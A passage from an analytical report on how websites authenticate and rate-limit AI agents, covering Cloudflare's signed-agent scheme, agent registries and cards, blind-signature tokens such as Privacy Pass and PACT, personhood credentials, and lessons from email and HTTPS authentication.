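| Disabled people using agents | If the agent's operator does | Depends on the agent | The operator or the user | Documented for CAPTCHAs, predicted for agents |

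### Small companies and search engines

When Browserbase joined Cloudflare's signing scheme, it complained that defences against abuse were also limiting agents that did useful work. This is weak evidence, because Browserbase was advertising the remedy and gave no figures, but it does describe something that was happening. Cloudflare's first group of signed agents included Browserbase and a similar company, Anchor Browser, alongside OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, even though both companies are smaller than OpenAI.

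A start-up's main difficulty would be the number of lists. Akamai, HUMAN Security and Vercel also recognise agents, and the card networks keep their own directories. If applying to each of six lists and maintaining the entry took two working days a year, the total would be twelve days. That would be negligible for Meta, but a start-up with one engineer would lose more than half a month of her work.

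The start-up could avoid some of this by using a hosted browser that signs requests under the browser company's name. But if that company's other customers misbehaved and websites stopped trusting the signature, the start-up's agent would lose access too.

Nottingham reports that some engineers fear standardised authentication could lead to a web where every bot has to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new bots and push some markets towards a few large companies. He says this fear is one reason for the dispute over whether the standard should help websites control which bots get in. It is still a prediction about how websites would use the standard.

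A small search engine faces the same applications and has more to lose from each refusal. If one restaurant refuses TableWatch, the user may find a table elsewhere, but a search engine that can't read a website will have a gap in its results, and people who notice enough gaps will go back to Google. In the closest available measurement, a test by Chen and colleagues, 5.7% of popular sites refused an unfamiliar bot called "researchbot". A new search engine refused at the same rate would be missing about one popular site in eighteen, even if it had done nothing wrong.

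Lee and Becker accept that established search companies have an unfair advantage when one crawler collects pages for both search and AI training. A site owner who objects to training may still let the crawler in because she needs the search traffic. They add that this advantage gives newcomers a reason to be evasive. Cloudflare nevertheless accommodated the combined crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft in September. A new search engine with no visitors to send to websites would have had much less bargaining power.

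### OpenClaw and models at home

According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw can run on the user's own computer or a rented virtual machine, and can browse, scrape websites and spend money. Its makers publish the code but don't run the copies, so nobody could register "OpenClaw" with Cloudflare and honestly promise that every copy would obey robots.txt.

Cloudflare accepted Block's Goose as a signed agent, so open code alone doesn't shut an agent out. But Goose had a company behind it, and Lee doesn't explain where a local copy would keep the signing key. Shipping the key with every copy would expose it, and keeping it on Block's servers would make the agent depend on Block.

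A shared identity would also make honest users suffer for the mistakes of careless ones. DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* describes attackers taking over badly configured OpenClaw servers and using them for scraping. DataDome says it detects and blocks this traffic. If all OpenClaw users signed with one identity, sites could stop trusting all of them because of the hijacked servers.

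DataDome, which sells the protection, makes its claim only about hijacked copies of OpenClaw. Websites would be going further if they refused OpenClaw's honest users. But DataDome seems likely to block some of them by mistake, because it judges traffic partly by device characteristics and the reputation of the network address. An honest user who rents a server from the same host as a hijacked copy may share many of the traits it checks.

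Requiring authentication would disadvantage people who run their own agents, whatever model they use. Websites usually can't see which model an agent uses, and request signing doesn't reveal it. An open-weight model can run through a hosted browser with a recognised signature, while OpenClaw running at home with a commercial model can lack one. The requirement would still affect open-weight models indirectly, because one of the main reasons to run them at home is to avoid depending on a company.

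A woman who runs her own agent could still buy a domain, create a key and register herself as its operator. Websites would then recognise her on every visit, which most people would find excessive for something like reading a menu. She could instead use a hosted browser, but the company hosting it would see her browsing. Or she could let the agent control her ordinary browser and hope websites mistake it for a person, which would work only until detectors improve.

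Lee and Becker concede part of this problem, writing that Cloudflare's system of trust may not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable" and that small sources of traffic need privacy. They suggest exploring ways to limit request rates while preserving privacy. Cloudflare had not excluded home users as a class by late 2026, but its staff recognized that its system might do so.

### Archives and auditors

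Cloudflare's scheme already covers large archives. Its documentation lists the Internet Archive and Common Crawl as examples of archiving bots, and the Library of Congress as an example of academic research. Institutions like these can sign their requests, apply to the scheme and answer complaints.

The place of web archives may be less secure than it looks. Cloudflare's classification has a level called "full" for bots that summarise and reproduce what they collect, and Lee and Becker write that bots which reproduce content in full cannot be verified. An archive that shows readers old copies of web pages reproduces content in full, in the ordinary sense of the words. Cloudflare may classify the Internet Archive differently or make an exception for it, but neither its documentation nor Lee and Becker explain how the two rules fit together.

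On 1 July Cloudflare also added a preference for "reference" use (indexing, excerpts and links) to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. Lee and Becker say that a bot caught abusing these preference signals will lose its verified status. Read strictly, this would mean that web archives violate a preference that many site owners never wrote themselves. There is no sign that Cloudflare has removed an archive on these grounds.

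In *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, Hogg and Hwang (2025) predicted that blocking AI crawlers by default would hurt academic research and start-ups, while large companies would pay for access. They cite the head of Common Crawl, who warned that removing content from open archives could "kill the open web". Common Crawl has an obvious interest here, since it runs such an archive. Website owners may find it hard to decide whether to let Common Crawl collect their pages, because both linguists and companies training chatbots can use the archive.

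Researchers who investigate websites have nearly the opposite problem from OpenClaw's users. They can prove who they are, but a website may block them because of who they are. Rescorla and Barnes give the examples of an employment or housing site that blocks a bot checking for discrimination, a government site that blocks one tracking law enforcement, and a shop that blocks price comparisons. These are predictions, but they seem plausible.

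The audit would face the same problem as Gillmor's price-checking bot if websites refused unsigned visitors. Joining Cloudflare's list wouldn't solve this, because the list's conduct rules forbid evading site owners' preferences, and an employer could exclude the audit with a line in robots.txt. Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials for this reason.

### People who need an agent to use the web

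For a blind person, an agent may be the easiest way to use a website that works badly with a screen reader. If the site refuses the agent, she has to go back to the page she could not use. CAPTCHAs have already shut out some disabled people, but the harm from refusing agents is so far a prediction. Nottingham reports that some people see finer control over bots as an overreach that could affect accessibility tools.

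The barrier she meets depends on the agent she uses. With ChatGPT or Muse, a large company can sign for her, and authentication might spare her some CAPTCHAs. She would still be blocked by websites that refuse all agents, with or without proof. If she runs a local agent because she doesn't want a company to know about her health, she has the same problem as everyone else who runs one.

Cloudflare's list has an "Accessibility" category, but it covers bots that scan websites to check whether disabled people can use them. An agent that fills in a form for a blind person would count as an ordinary agent. A website that wanted to admit assistive agents and refuse others would need a way to tell them apart, and asking users whether they are disabled would be intrusive. An organisation that vetted the software could vouch for the agent without revealing anything about the user.

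### A gatekeeper with agents of its own

Cloudflare decides which bots count as verified, and it also sells products to people who build agents. In July 2025, Hogg and Hwang saw a conflict of interest. They asked whether a new AI crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners might end up on the block list. They also objected that Cloudflare could change the list on its own.

The article somewhat overstates Cloudflare's reach. It says that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots, but also that only about 20% of websites use its network. The 82% appears to be Cloudflare's share of the market for bot detection. A company that can close a fifth of the web to an agent is powerful enough for the argument to hold without the larger number.

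A month later, Cloudflare launched signed agents and drew a similar complaint from Jordi Montes, a programmer who had built a payment service for agents. Ingram quotes him in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* as calling the scheme "an allowlist for the open web". Montes accepted that agents need identities, but wanted a way to prove them that didn't depend on any one company. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, raised similar concerns. Both men stood to benefit if agents could access websites easily.

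Cloudflare's conflict of interest is more direct for agents than for crawlers. Its hosted browser went into the signed agents category in August 2025 alongside Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which sell much the same thing, so Cloudflare was setting the terms of entry for its competitors. Jones and colleagues list two products it has added since, an agent browser called Kitesurf and a search product for agents.

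Galilee and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, reply that the company uses the same systems as its customers, with "no privileged path" for its own products. Cloudflare's conduct so far is consistent with this. It admitted both competitors in the first group and gives its own hosted browser the lowest possible bot score. But outsiders can't properly check the claim, because staff have judged applications against an internal rubric and Laxman doesn't say how many they rejected. Cloudflare could largely settle the matter by publishing its rejections, sorted by reason, and how long its own products and its competitors' products had to wait.

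Its supporters can also point out, as Laxman does, that website owners make the final decision. This is true, and it is an important difference from an app store, whose refusal is final. An owner who wants TableWatch can let it in, but she first has to know that it exists and that her CDN is blocking it. Hogg and Hwang stress how much defaults matter, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. All its customers can search the directory of known bots and set rules for search, agents and training. But according to Cloudflare's *BotBase*, only customers who pay for enterprise bot management get the view that helps them single out one bot in their security settings.

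Cloudflare has to keep its customers happy, which gives agents some protection. It withdrew some of its planned defaults in 2026, and a restaurant that keeps losing bookings can move to another CDN. But the restaurant may never find out about the bookings it lost. Small agents have the least protection, because few owners will notice their absence.

Galilee and colleagues also argue that Web Bot Auth is an open standard that anyone can implement. Nemethi, who called Cloudflare's scheme a competitive moat, agreed that the signature method was sound but objected to Cloudflare's list of verified keys. Anyone can make a key under the standard, but Cloudflare still chooses which keys count as verified on its network.

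### What happened to the "choke points"

Defenders of the standard can say that the IETF told its working group not to create new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The phrase comes from an early *DRAFT Charter*, which also called for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and websites.

The approved charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, contains neither the phrase nor the reference to new bots. It says that authentication can add burden to bots and websites, and commits the group to consider this while "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". An earlier IETF revision already had this wording. The final version still promises that the group's guide to running the system will address effects on the openness of the web, but the group missed its August date for that guide.

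"Bottlenecks" may have been meant as a plainer word for the same thing. The new sentence is still weaker, because a "barrier to new bots" specifically limits who can enter, whereas a large company can bear a "burden" as well as a newcomer can.

The stronger wording would not have restrained Cloudflare much either. In his slides for an IETF meeting in Madrid, Nottingham distinguished choke points in authorisation, which he said the web already had, from choke points in the root of identity, which would be new. Web Bot Auth does fairly well at avoiding choke points in identity. Operators publish keys on their own domains, which they can buy from many sellers, and no single company issues the keys. Cloudflare's power lies in authorisation, because it decides whom to trust, and the group's charter leaves the reputation of bots out of scope.

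### Could anyone run a rival list?

Cloudflare's other answer is that anyone can publish a list of trusted agents. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a common format for such lists, called registries. The format is very simple. A registry is a text file with one web address per line, and each address leads to information about an agent:

```
# Agents that look for restaurant tables
https://tablewatch.example/agent
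https://agent.example/card
```

The curator can put the file on GitHub or an ordinary web server, or send it by email. Cloudflare published a demonstration that lets a common web server load several registries at once, so a restaurant could combine its CDN's list with one from a trade association.

The address can lead to a Signature Agent Card, which works like a business card for the agent. The current proposal comes from Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*; two of them work for Cloudflare and one for Amazon. TableWatch's card might look like this, with invented details:

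```
{
  "client_id": "https://tablewatch.example/agent",
  "client_name": "TableWatch",
  "contacts": ["mailto:help@tablewatch.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://tablewatch.example/.well-known/
               http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "targeted-content": "Restaurant booking pages",
    "rfc9309-compliance": ["User-Agent", "Disallow"],
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
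  }
}
```

The first line gives the card's own address, and "jwks_uri" shows where to find the public keys. "Fetcher" means that a user starts each visit, while a "crawler" works through pages by itself. The last two lines show which robots.txt instructions the agent follows and how many requests per second a website should expect. A card can also describe the agent's purpose or link to its network addresses.

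Most fields on the card are optional, and the operator fills them in himself. A dishonest operator could promise one request per second and send a thousand. The card still gives the restaurant someone to contact and a promise to compare with the agent's behaviour. A website can find the card from the signed request, without consulting a registry. The registry is there to show that somebody has looked at TableWatch and thinks it deserves to get in.

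Publishing that judgement costs almost nothing, which should encourage many competing lists. Several companies already keep one. Vercel's *Bot Management* describes a directory of legitimate bots that Vercel's protection lets through automatically. A library association could keep a list for archives, and a disability charity could keep one for assistive agents. A registry can also be private, so a group of hotels could share one without revealing whom they trust.

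Forming a good judgement takes much more work, because someone has to check applications, watch for misconduct and act when an attacker steals a key. Cloudflare sees traffic to a fifth of the web, so it can notice an agent that behaves well at one site and badly at a hundred others, which a volunteer with a text file can't do. But Cloudflare now receives about seven times as many applications a year as in 2023, and even it could no longer review them all by hand.

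Agent developers would also prefer fewer lists. Rescorla and Barnes make this point about the organisations that would vouch for bots in their scheme. They say bots do best if a few credentials work almost everywhere, and worst if websites keep asking for new ones. They compare this with the certificates behind secure websites, where millions of sites rely on far fewer issuers.

Copying would add to this effect. Microlink's *CloudFlare Bot Directory* is a free package containing Cloudflare's list of more than 500 verified bots, which other websites can use to decide which bots to admit. It saves them a lot of work, but it also spreads Cloudflare's decisions to sites that are not its customers. If Cloudflare rejected TableWatch, a restaurant that used the package would exclude it too, probably without anyone there having heard of TableWatch.

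Websites will therefore probably converge on a few large lists, run mainly by CDNs and payment networks, with specialist registries filling some of the gaps. Several lists would still be better than one, because an agent that Cloudflare rejected could get in at sites behind Akamai, and a good record there would help it argue that Cloudflare had made a mistake.

The importance of the specialist registries depends largely on whether Cloudflare's customers can use them in place of its own list. A restaurant that runs its own server can load any registry it likes, but most small restaurants will never do so. In October 2025 Cloudflare said it was working to build registries into its bot management and rules. In August 2026 Laxman described plans to let operators manage their entries and, eventually, ask websites for admission, but did not mention letting site owners choose another curator. If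 Cloudflare offered that choice as a simple setting, a charity's list of assistive agents could reach millions of websites. Otherwise the charity would have to persuade Cloudflare to list each agent.

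## Can an agent be trusted without being named?

A list of trusted agents has to name them, so if a woman who runs OpenClaw at home joined one, websites would recognise her on every visit. Many sites don't need to know who their visitors are. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026), a technical essay from the maker of the Firefox browser, argues that bots do harm because they can work on a scale that people can't. If a site knew that each visitor was keeping to a limit, it could prevent this abuse without knowing who anyone was.

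The difficulty is counting visits without recognising the visitor. The essential technique is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s to make electronic money untraceable.

### Signing a token without seeing it

Blind signing can be done with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The user writes a random number on a slip and seals it inside. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a token, then signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper transfers the signature to the slip, so the user has a signed number that the issuer has never seen.

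The digital version uses arithmetic with remainders. In this toy example, every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret.

1. The agent picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2.
2. It raises the blinding number to the public power and multiplies the result by the token. This gives 2³ × 5 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. It sends the 7 to the issuer.
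3. The issuer checks the user's account and signs by raising 7 to its secret power. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves 28. It sends back the 28.
4. The agent divides by its blinding number and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on the token.
5. The agent gives the website the token and the signature, 5 and 14. The site raises 14 to the public power. 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine. The site records the 5 as spent.

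The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the website saw 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't match the two visits, because almost any token could have produced the same 7. For example, a token of 10 with a blinding number of 16 would also have produced it. Real keys have more than 600 digits, which makes the secret number infeasible to work out.

### A hundred tokens a day

Suppose an email provider issues 100 tokens a day to each account, and a restaurant-booking site requires one token per page. An agent that opens 30 pages to find a table uses 30 tokens. The site can check that all 30 are valid and unused, but it can't tell from the tokens whether they came from one agent or thirty. A scraper that wanted a million pages a day would need 10,000 email accounts, so the limit works only if the provider can stop one person from opening thousands of accounts.

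An agent also has to share these tokens across every site it visits, so if it uses all 100 on restaurant sites, it has none left for train sites. The IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts* include an alternative called Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials. The agent gets a single credential that it can show up to 100 times at each site, and the site can't link those uses to each other.

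Neither design handles misconduct well. If an agent uses 20 of its 100 tokens to post spam, the site can't cancel the other 80, because they look like everyone else's. The issuer could cancel every outstanding token, but that would penalise all its honest users. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, the agent hands over its credential with each request and needs a fresh one back before it can make another request. The site can cut the agent off by not returning one (*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT*, 2026). Samuel Schlesinger of Google, who works on the design, told an IETF meeting in November 2025 that Cloudflare and Google were exploring it as a way to limit AI agents (*Anonymous Credit Tokens*).

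None of this hides the rest of the request. If all 30 page requests come from one home internet connection, the site can link them by their IP address.

### From CAPTCHAs to approved iPhones

Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs were a particular nuisance to people using Tor, a network that hides their addresses. Privacy Pass began in 2018 as a remedy. A user who solved one CAPTCHA received several blindly signed tokens and used them at other sites instead of solving more. The primer *Anonymous credentials* (2026) calls Privacy Pass the most widely deployed standard of its kind. Subscribers to the search engine Kagi, for example, can use it to show that they have paid, without linking their searches to their accounts.

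A solved CAPTCHA is poor evidence of a human user now that programs can solve them too, so companies looked for evidence that is harder to obtain in bulk. In *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), engineers from Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare proposed one form of it, which Apple introduced across its devices in 2022. An iPhone proves to Apple that it is genuine, a separate company signs a token, and the website accepts the token in place of a CAPTCHA. The user stays anonymous as long as Apple and the signing company don't pool what they know.

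The iPhone's proof is an attestation, a signed statement by a device or its maker that the device has approved hardware or software. The maker typically builds a secret key into a chip at the factory. The chip signs a record of the software the device has loaded, and the checker compares the record with a list of approved versions. The owner can't make the chip sign a false record. This stops fraudsters from faking a thousand phones, but an honest owner who installs an unapproved operating system also fails the check.

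Attestation would exclude many people who have done nothing wrong. Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* lists desktop Linux users, people with older Windows machines, employees whose company has switched attestation off, and Tor users. Prosopo sells bot detection for visitors without tokens, so it benefits from a long list, but those groups exist. Many local agents would fail too, because people often run them on Linux or in a container, a sealed-off environment for software. Attestation doesn't keep agents out either, because, as Prosopo notes, a program running on a genuine device can use that device's tokens.

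Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal of 2023 went further, because it would have attested to the browser as well as the device and operating system. According to Mozilla, users would have lost control both to the company that approved systems and to the websites that chose which browsers to accept. A new browser, or an agent with its own browser, might never have been accepted widely enough to be usable. Google had considered withholding the attestation from a small share of visits so that sites couldn't insist on it. Critics still filled the project's public pages with objections, and Google dropped the proposal the same year.

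Google then turned to a narrower version for web pages shown inside Android apps. Android apps can already ask Google whether a phone runs approved software, and some banking apps block phones running an alternative version of Android. A bank that wanted the same assurance about agents could require customers to use agents through its app.

### How PACT would work

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced on 22 June 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify, are meant to avoid this dependence on hardware. *Cloudflare teams up with big browsers to help websites* (Claburn, 2026) describes the aim as separating desirable from undesirable traffic, whether from people or bots. According to Mozilla's essay, a limit can be based on anything a user already has, such as a phone number or a paid subscription, if an attacker can't cheaply get thousands of them.

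Suppose the woman with OpenClaw subscribes to an online newspaper.

1. The newspaper gives her browser a blindly signed endorsement. PACT's designers call the newspaper an "anchor".
2. Her agent opens a restaurant's booking page. The "moderator", which may be the restaurant's own server or a service such as its CDN, names the anchors it trusts.
3. The agent proves that it has an endorsement from one of those anchors, without revealing which. The moderator marks the endorsement as used and issues a credential with a hidden balance.
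4. The agent shows the credential on later requests. The moderator learns only whether the balance is high enough. It can raise or lower the balance, or decline to renew the credential.

The third step matters because a site that could see the anchor would learn which newspaper she reads, and the full set of her anchors might identify her.

The credential also doesn't reveal whether she or her agent is browsing. If the agent misbehaves, her balance falls, so she has a reason to supervise it. Alternatively, an operator such as Meta could act as an anchor for its agents, and websites could decide whether to trust that operator. Galilee and colleagues favour relying on sites that already know the user from her logins or purchases.

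Anonymity would help Gillmor's price-checking bot because a shop couldn't single it out by name. It would also address part of the complaint by EFF (2026), a digital rights group, that sites could use cryptographic names to block competitors and dissidents.

PACT's specification is called Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE). Schlesinger (2026) reported that participants in a May workshop on PACT at Cloudflare's London office had set up a project under that name to develop the design. The first draft, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), appeared on 6 July. It was an individual proposal that no IETF working group had adopted, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF has opened a mailing list for the subject but has not formed a working group.

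According to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026), PACT was not in use at the end of July. In August, Microsoft began testing Automatic Verification in an early version of its Edge browser. The setting lets a user who has recently solved a CAPTCHA at one participating site skip it at another. Prosopo reports that it runs on Google's older token software with Microsoft's own list of issuers, so it is closer to the original Privacy Pass than to the system in the July draft.

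### Who would get to vouch?

On paper, any website could be an anchor. In practice, the design favours large ones.

Endorsements protect privacy better when many people hold them from the same anchor. If only thirty people do, a moderator that accepts few other anchors can narrow a visitor down to a small group. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore suggest that browser makers could disable an anchor's endorsements until enough people hold them. Under that rule, the developer of TableWatch could not serve as an anchor for his thirty users, however honest he was.

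Hiding the anchor also requires giving every new credential the same starting balance. If a moderator gave bank customers 500 requests and webmail users 20, the balance would reveal which kind of endorsement each visitor had used. Mozilla accepts that the starting balance has to suit the weakest anchor in the pool, which gives moderators a reason to exclude weak anchors.

One person can hold several endorsements, so the total number of requests also matters. By Schlesinger and colleagues' formula, a user with *E* endorsements who can make *X* requests before losing a credential can make *X* × *E* requests in total. If *X* is 50 and *E* is six, the total is 300. Each anchor that a moderator adds lets in more honest visitors but may also give abusive ones another endorsement.

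Finally, a moderator can't see which anchor is vouching for spammers. If a thief stole one anchor's key and issued unlimited endorsements, the moderator would notice only that abuse had increased somewhere in the pool. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would show how much abuse comes through each anchor without exposing any individual. A small anchor could use them to show that it is trustworthy, but the July draft contains only a note to write this part later. Until the statistics exist, a cautious moderator will probably choose a few famous companies as anchors.

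There are no rules yet for settling disputes about these choices. Prosopo compares PACT with the certificates behind secure websites, for which browser makers and certificate issuers took roughly two decades to develop workable oversight. Apple is also absent, so a site that required tokens would turn away Safari users unless Apple joined or the site accepted Apple's own tokens. The announcement also doesn't define "personhood". CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) points out that PACT relies on sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" but seems to stretch the word to cover software acting for a person.

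*PACT* (2026), an essay by a specialist in internet measurement, makes the harshest case against the system it is named after. It predicts that people will sell tokens, as they once sold CAPTCHA solutions, and that issuers will respond by tying tokens to approved hardware, bringing back the system Google abandoned. Resale seems likely. If an endorsement good for 50 requests sold for 5p, a million requests would cost £1,000, which might deter someone copying recipes but not a ticket tout. The return to approved hardware is less certain, because issuers could instead give each paying subscriber fewer endorsements. Still, requiring hardware would be a tempting shortcut for the companies that make it.

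The essay also lists programs that have no subscriptions or accounts, such as internet scanners, archives and feed readers. Mozilla says that a visitor without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, so nobody would be worse off than today. That holds only as long as websites keep those alternatives, and the protocol does not require them to. The essay calls for a promise that sites will never penalise visitors for lacking a token.

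### One person behind many agents

PACT can slow a person down, but it can't limit her to one vote or four concert tickets, because she may have endorsements from her newspaper, her email provider and her phone company. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a stricter kind of token, a credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing which one. An issuer must give each person only one. A site must be able to recognise the same holder when she returns, without the issuer or other sites being able to trace what she does there.

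Her software can meet the second condition by combining a secret in the credential with the website's name to produce a code that is always the same at one site but different at every other site. If she sends ten agents to a ticket seller, all ten show the same code, so the seller can limit them to four seats in total. Unlike Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, the code would stay the same if a banned user changed his username, so a ban would last. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick suggested a similar remedy for pseudonyms that are easy to replace, also using blind signatures.

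Adler and colleagues included AI agents among the uses for personhood credentials, since a person could show that her agent acts for someone real. The credentials would show how many people are behind a group of agents. They wouldn't show that she asked for a particular purchase or that nobody has hijacked her agent, and she might have rented out her credential. A ticket tout who rented a hundred people's credentials could still buy 400 seats, at four per person, though each person would have only one credential to rent out and would risk a lasting ban.

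Limiting each person to one credential makes credentials harder to issue. A government could check identity documents, and the company behind World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises. People without papers would need another route, and many others would not want their eyes scanned to have an agent book a restaurant table. If several issuers operate independently, a person may also be able to get one credential from each.

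| Scheme | Who may issue or vouch | What the user needs | Could a local agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Privacy Pass | A CAPTCHA provider such as Cloudflare | A solved CAPTCHA | Yes |
| Private Access Tokens | Apple, with a separate signing company | An approved Apple device | Only through Apple's software on such a device |
| Web Environment Integrity (withdrawn) | Makers of devices or operating systems | An approved device, system and browser | Unlikely with its own browser |
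| PACT | Any site that moderators trust | An account, subscription or similar | Yes, if its browser supports PACT |
| Personhood credentials | A government or another body that can prevent duplicates | Identity documents or a body scan | Yes, on its user's behalf |

None of these schemes examines the AI model, so using an open-weight model doesn't in itself shut an agent out, but the agent's device or browser might. An agent that controls its user's everyday browser could use the tokens already stored there, while one on a rented server would need its own software to collect them.

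### When the harm comes to light later

All these tokens work best when a site notices misconduct while it is happening. In the earlier example, a fraudster's agent booked a £600 hotel room with a stolen card, and the cardholder disputed the payment a week later. If the agent had used a PACT credential, the hotel's only chance to refuse to renew it would have been during one of the agent's visits. By the time of the dispute, nothing would have connected the booking to any credential still in use. Schlesinger and colleagues require this to hold even if the moderator has recorded every exchange, because otherwise moderators could track honest visitors too.

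The newspaper that endorsed the fraudster can't help, since it doesn't know where its endorsements went. A personhood credential would do slightly better, because the hotel could permanently ban the code attached to the booking, but it still couldn't find out whose code it was or ask anyone for the £600. If the agent had come from a company that signed its requests, the hotel could at least have contacted that company.

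A restaurant that only shows agents its menu has little to lose. An agent that opens the page 500 times uses a little of the restaurant's computing power, and the restaurant can refuse the next request. A hotel that lets anonymous agents book rooms would need other protection, such as an irreversible payment.

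## What happened when email, websites, phone calls and bank data required authentication?

People argued over whether to require proof of identity for email, websites, phone calls and bank accounts before they did for AI agents. In all four cases, strangers could easily pass for someone else, and eventually a regulator or a few large companies required proof. The results varied widely. Nearly all websites are now encrypted, up from a minority, and few small sites suffered. But Americans still get roughly as many robocalls as they did before phone companies had to sign calls.

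### Email: authenticated, and still in the spam folder

Email originally let senders put any address on the "From" line, so a fraudster could pose as a bank. Three standards address this. Under SPF, published in 2006, a domain's owner lists the network addresses that may send its mail. Under DKIM, from 2007, the sending server signs each message with a private key and the receiver fetches the public key from the domain, much as in Web Bot Auth. A spammer could still pass both checks for a domain he owned while the "From" line named a bank, because neither standard requires the domain it checks to be the one the reader sees. DMARC, from 2012, requires a checked domain to match the visible one and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

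Most senders could ignore email authentication for years. In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication on mail to Gmail addresses, and the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Gmail and Yahoo introduced stricter rules in February 2024. Gmail now requires SPF or DKIM from every sender, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders (Google's *Email sender guidelines*). A bulk sender is a domain that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. A domain that reaches this threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, according to Suped, an email software vendor.

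The 2024 rules came about 17 years after DKIM, but Google announced them only four months before the deadline. Google made it fairly easy to comply. Publishing the records costs nothing beyond the price of the domain. A bulk sender can satisfy the DMARC rule with a policy of "none", which means the sender requests no action on mail that fails. When mail fails a check, Gmail can temporarily slow it down and return an error code for the missing requirement, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

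The 75% figure measures unauthenticated mail, not spam. A spammer can buy a domain and set up all three authentication records in an afternoon, so bulk senders who authenticate must also keep spam complaints below 0.3%, or 15 per 5,000 messages, according to EmailCloud's *2024*. Gmail uses authentication to identify the sender and check its history, and mail from a sender with a bad history goes to the spam folder even if it is authenticated.

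Senders with no history also have a problem. A restaurant that runs its own mail server and sends forty booking confirmations a day is far below the bulk threshold and can set up SPF and DKIM for free. But forty messages a day build a reputation slowly, and the server's network address may have a bad reputation from a previous user. Gmail also slows mail from an address without a reverse DNS entry, which maps the address back to a name, and often only the hosting company can create that entry.

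People who run their own mail servers have complained about this for years, and many give up and send through a large provider. Figures on how many are hard to find, and the drift towards large providers began long before 2024, so the sender rules can't be the only cause. Still, TableWatch should probably expect the same, because a valid signature would not give it the history that Muse builds up in an hour.

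Shops have more reason to be lenient with agents than Gmail has with email, because a shop that refuses a shopping agent loses a sale, while Gmail loses very little when it wrongly files a newsletter as spam. But moving to a hosted service is a bigger sacrifice for some agent users than for email senders. The restaurant can hand its mail to a large provider and keep its own domain name, and its customers won't notice. An OpenClaw user who moves to a hosted browser gives up the privacy that made her run the agent at home.

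### Websites: free certificates came before the warnings

A website that uses HTTPS encrypts its traffic and presents a certificate showing that it controls its domain name. Without HTTPS, someone on the same café network can read a visitor's password or alter the page. HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but less than 40% of page loads used it in late 2015, when the non-profit certificate issuer Let's Encrypt opened its service (Let's Encrypt, 2017).

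Price was one reason, as a certificate could cost hundreds of dollars a year, according to the Internet Health Report. Installing one was also "technically really painful", a website owner of more than 20 years recalls in Conffab's *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*. Many small sites that took no payments saw no point in having one.

Let's Encrypt removed both obstacles with software that runs on the website's server. The software requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random value to publish at a particular address on the domain. If the value appears there, whoever runs the server evidently controls the domain, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. Certificates last 90 days, and the software repeats the process before they expire, so the owner doesn't have to renew them by hand. Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built the service, report that it had issued 538 million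 certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019. About a year later, Let's Encrypt was serving nearly 192 million websites with 13 staff and an annual budget of roughly $3.35 million, which is less than two cents per site (Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*).

Google's Chrome browser then began to penalize unencrypted pages. In January 2017 it started labeling them "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The share of page loads using HTTPS rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in early 2020. Mozilla (2025) found that among Firefox users, more than 90% of links and redirects pointed directly to HTTPS addresses by 2025.

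I think the order mattered a lot here, though it is hard to prove.

A site owner who saw the new label could remove it the same day for free. If Chrome had introduced it in 2014, small sites would have had to choose between a yearly bill and a warning that frightened visitors. Let's Encrypt was one of several causes of the growth. Google had favoured encrypted sites in its search results since 2014, and CDNs such as Cloudflare were also giving certificates away. Few sites were cut off completely, because browsers mostly warn about unencrypted pages but still open them.

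As a result, eavesdropping became much harder, but fraud did not. A certificate shows that the visitor has reached the domain in the address bar, but a phishing site can get one for its own domain as easily as a bank can. Increment points out that an online shop may need to do more to prove who it is.

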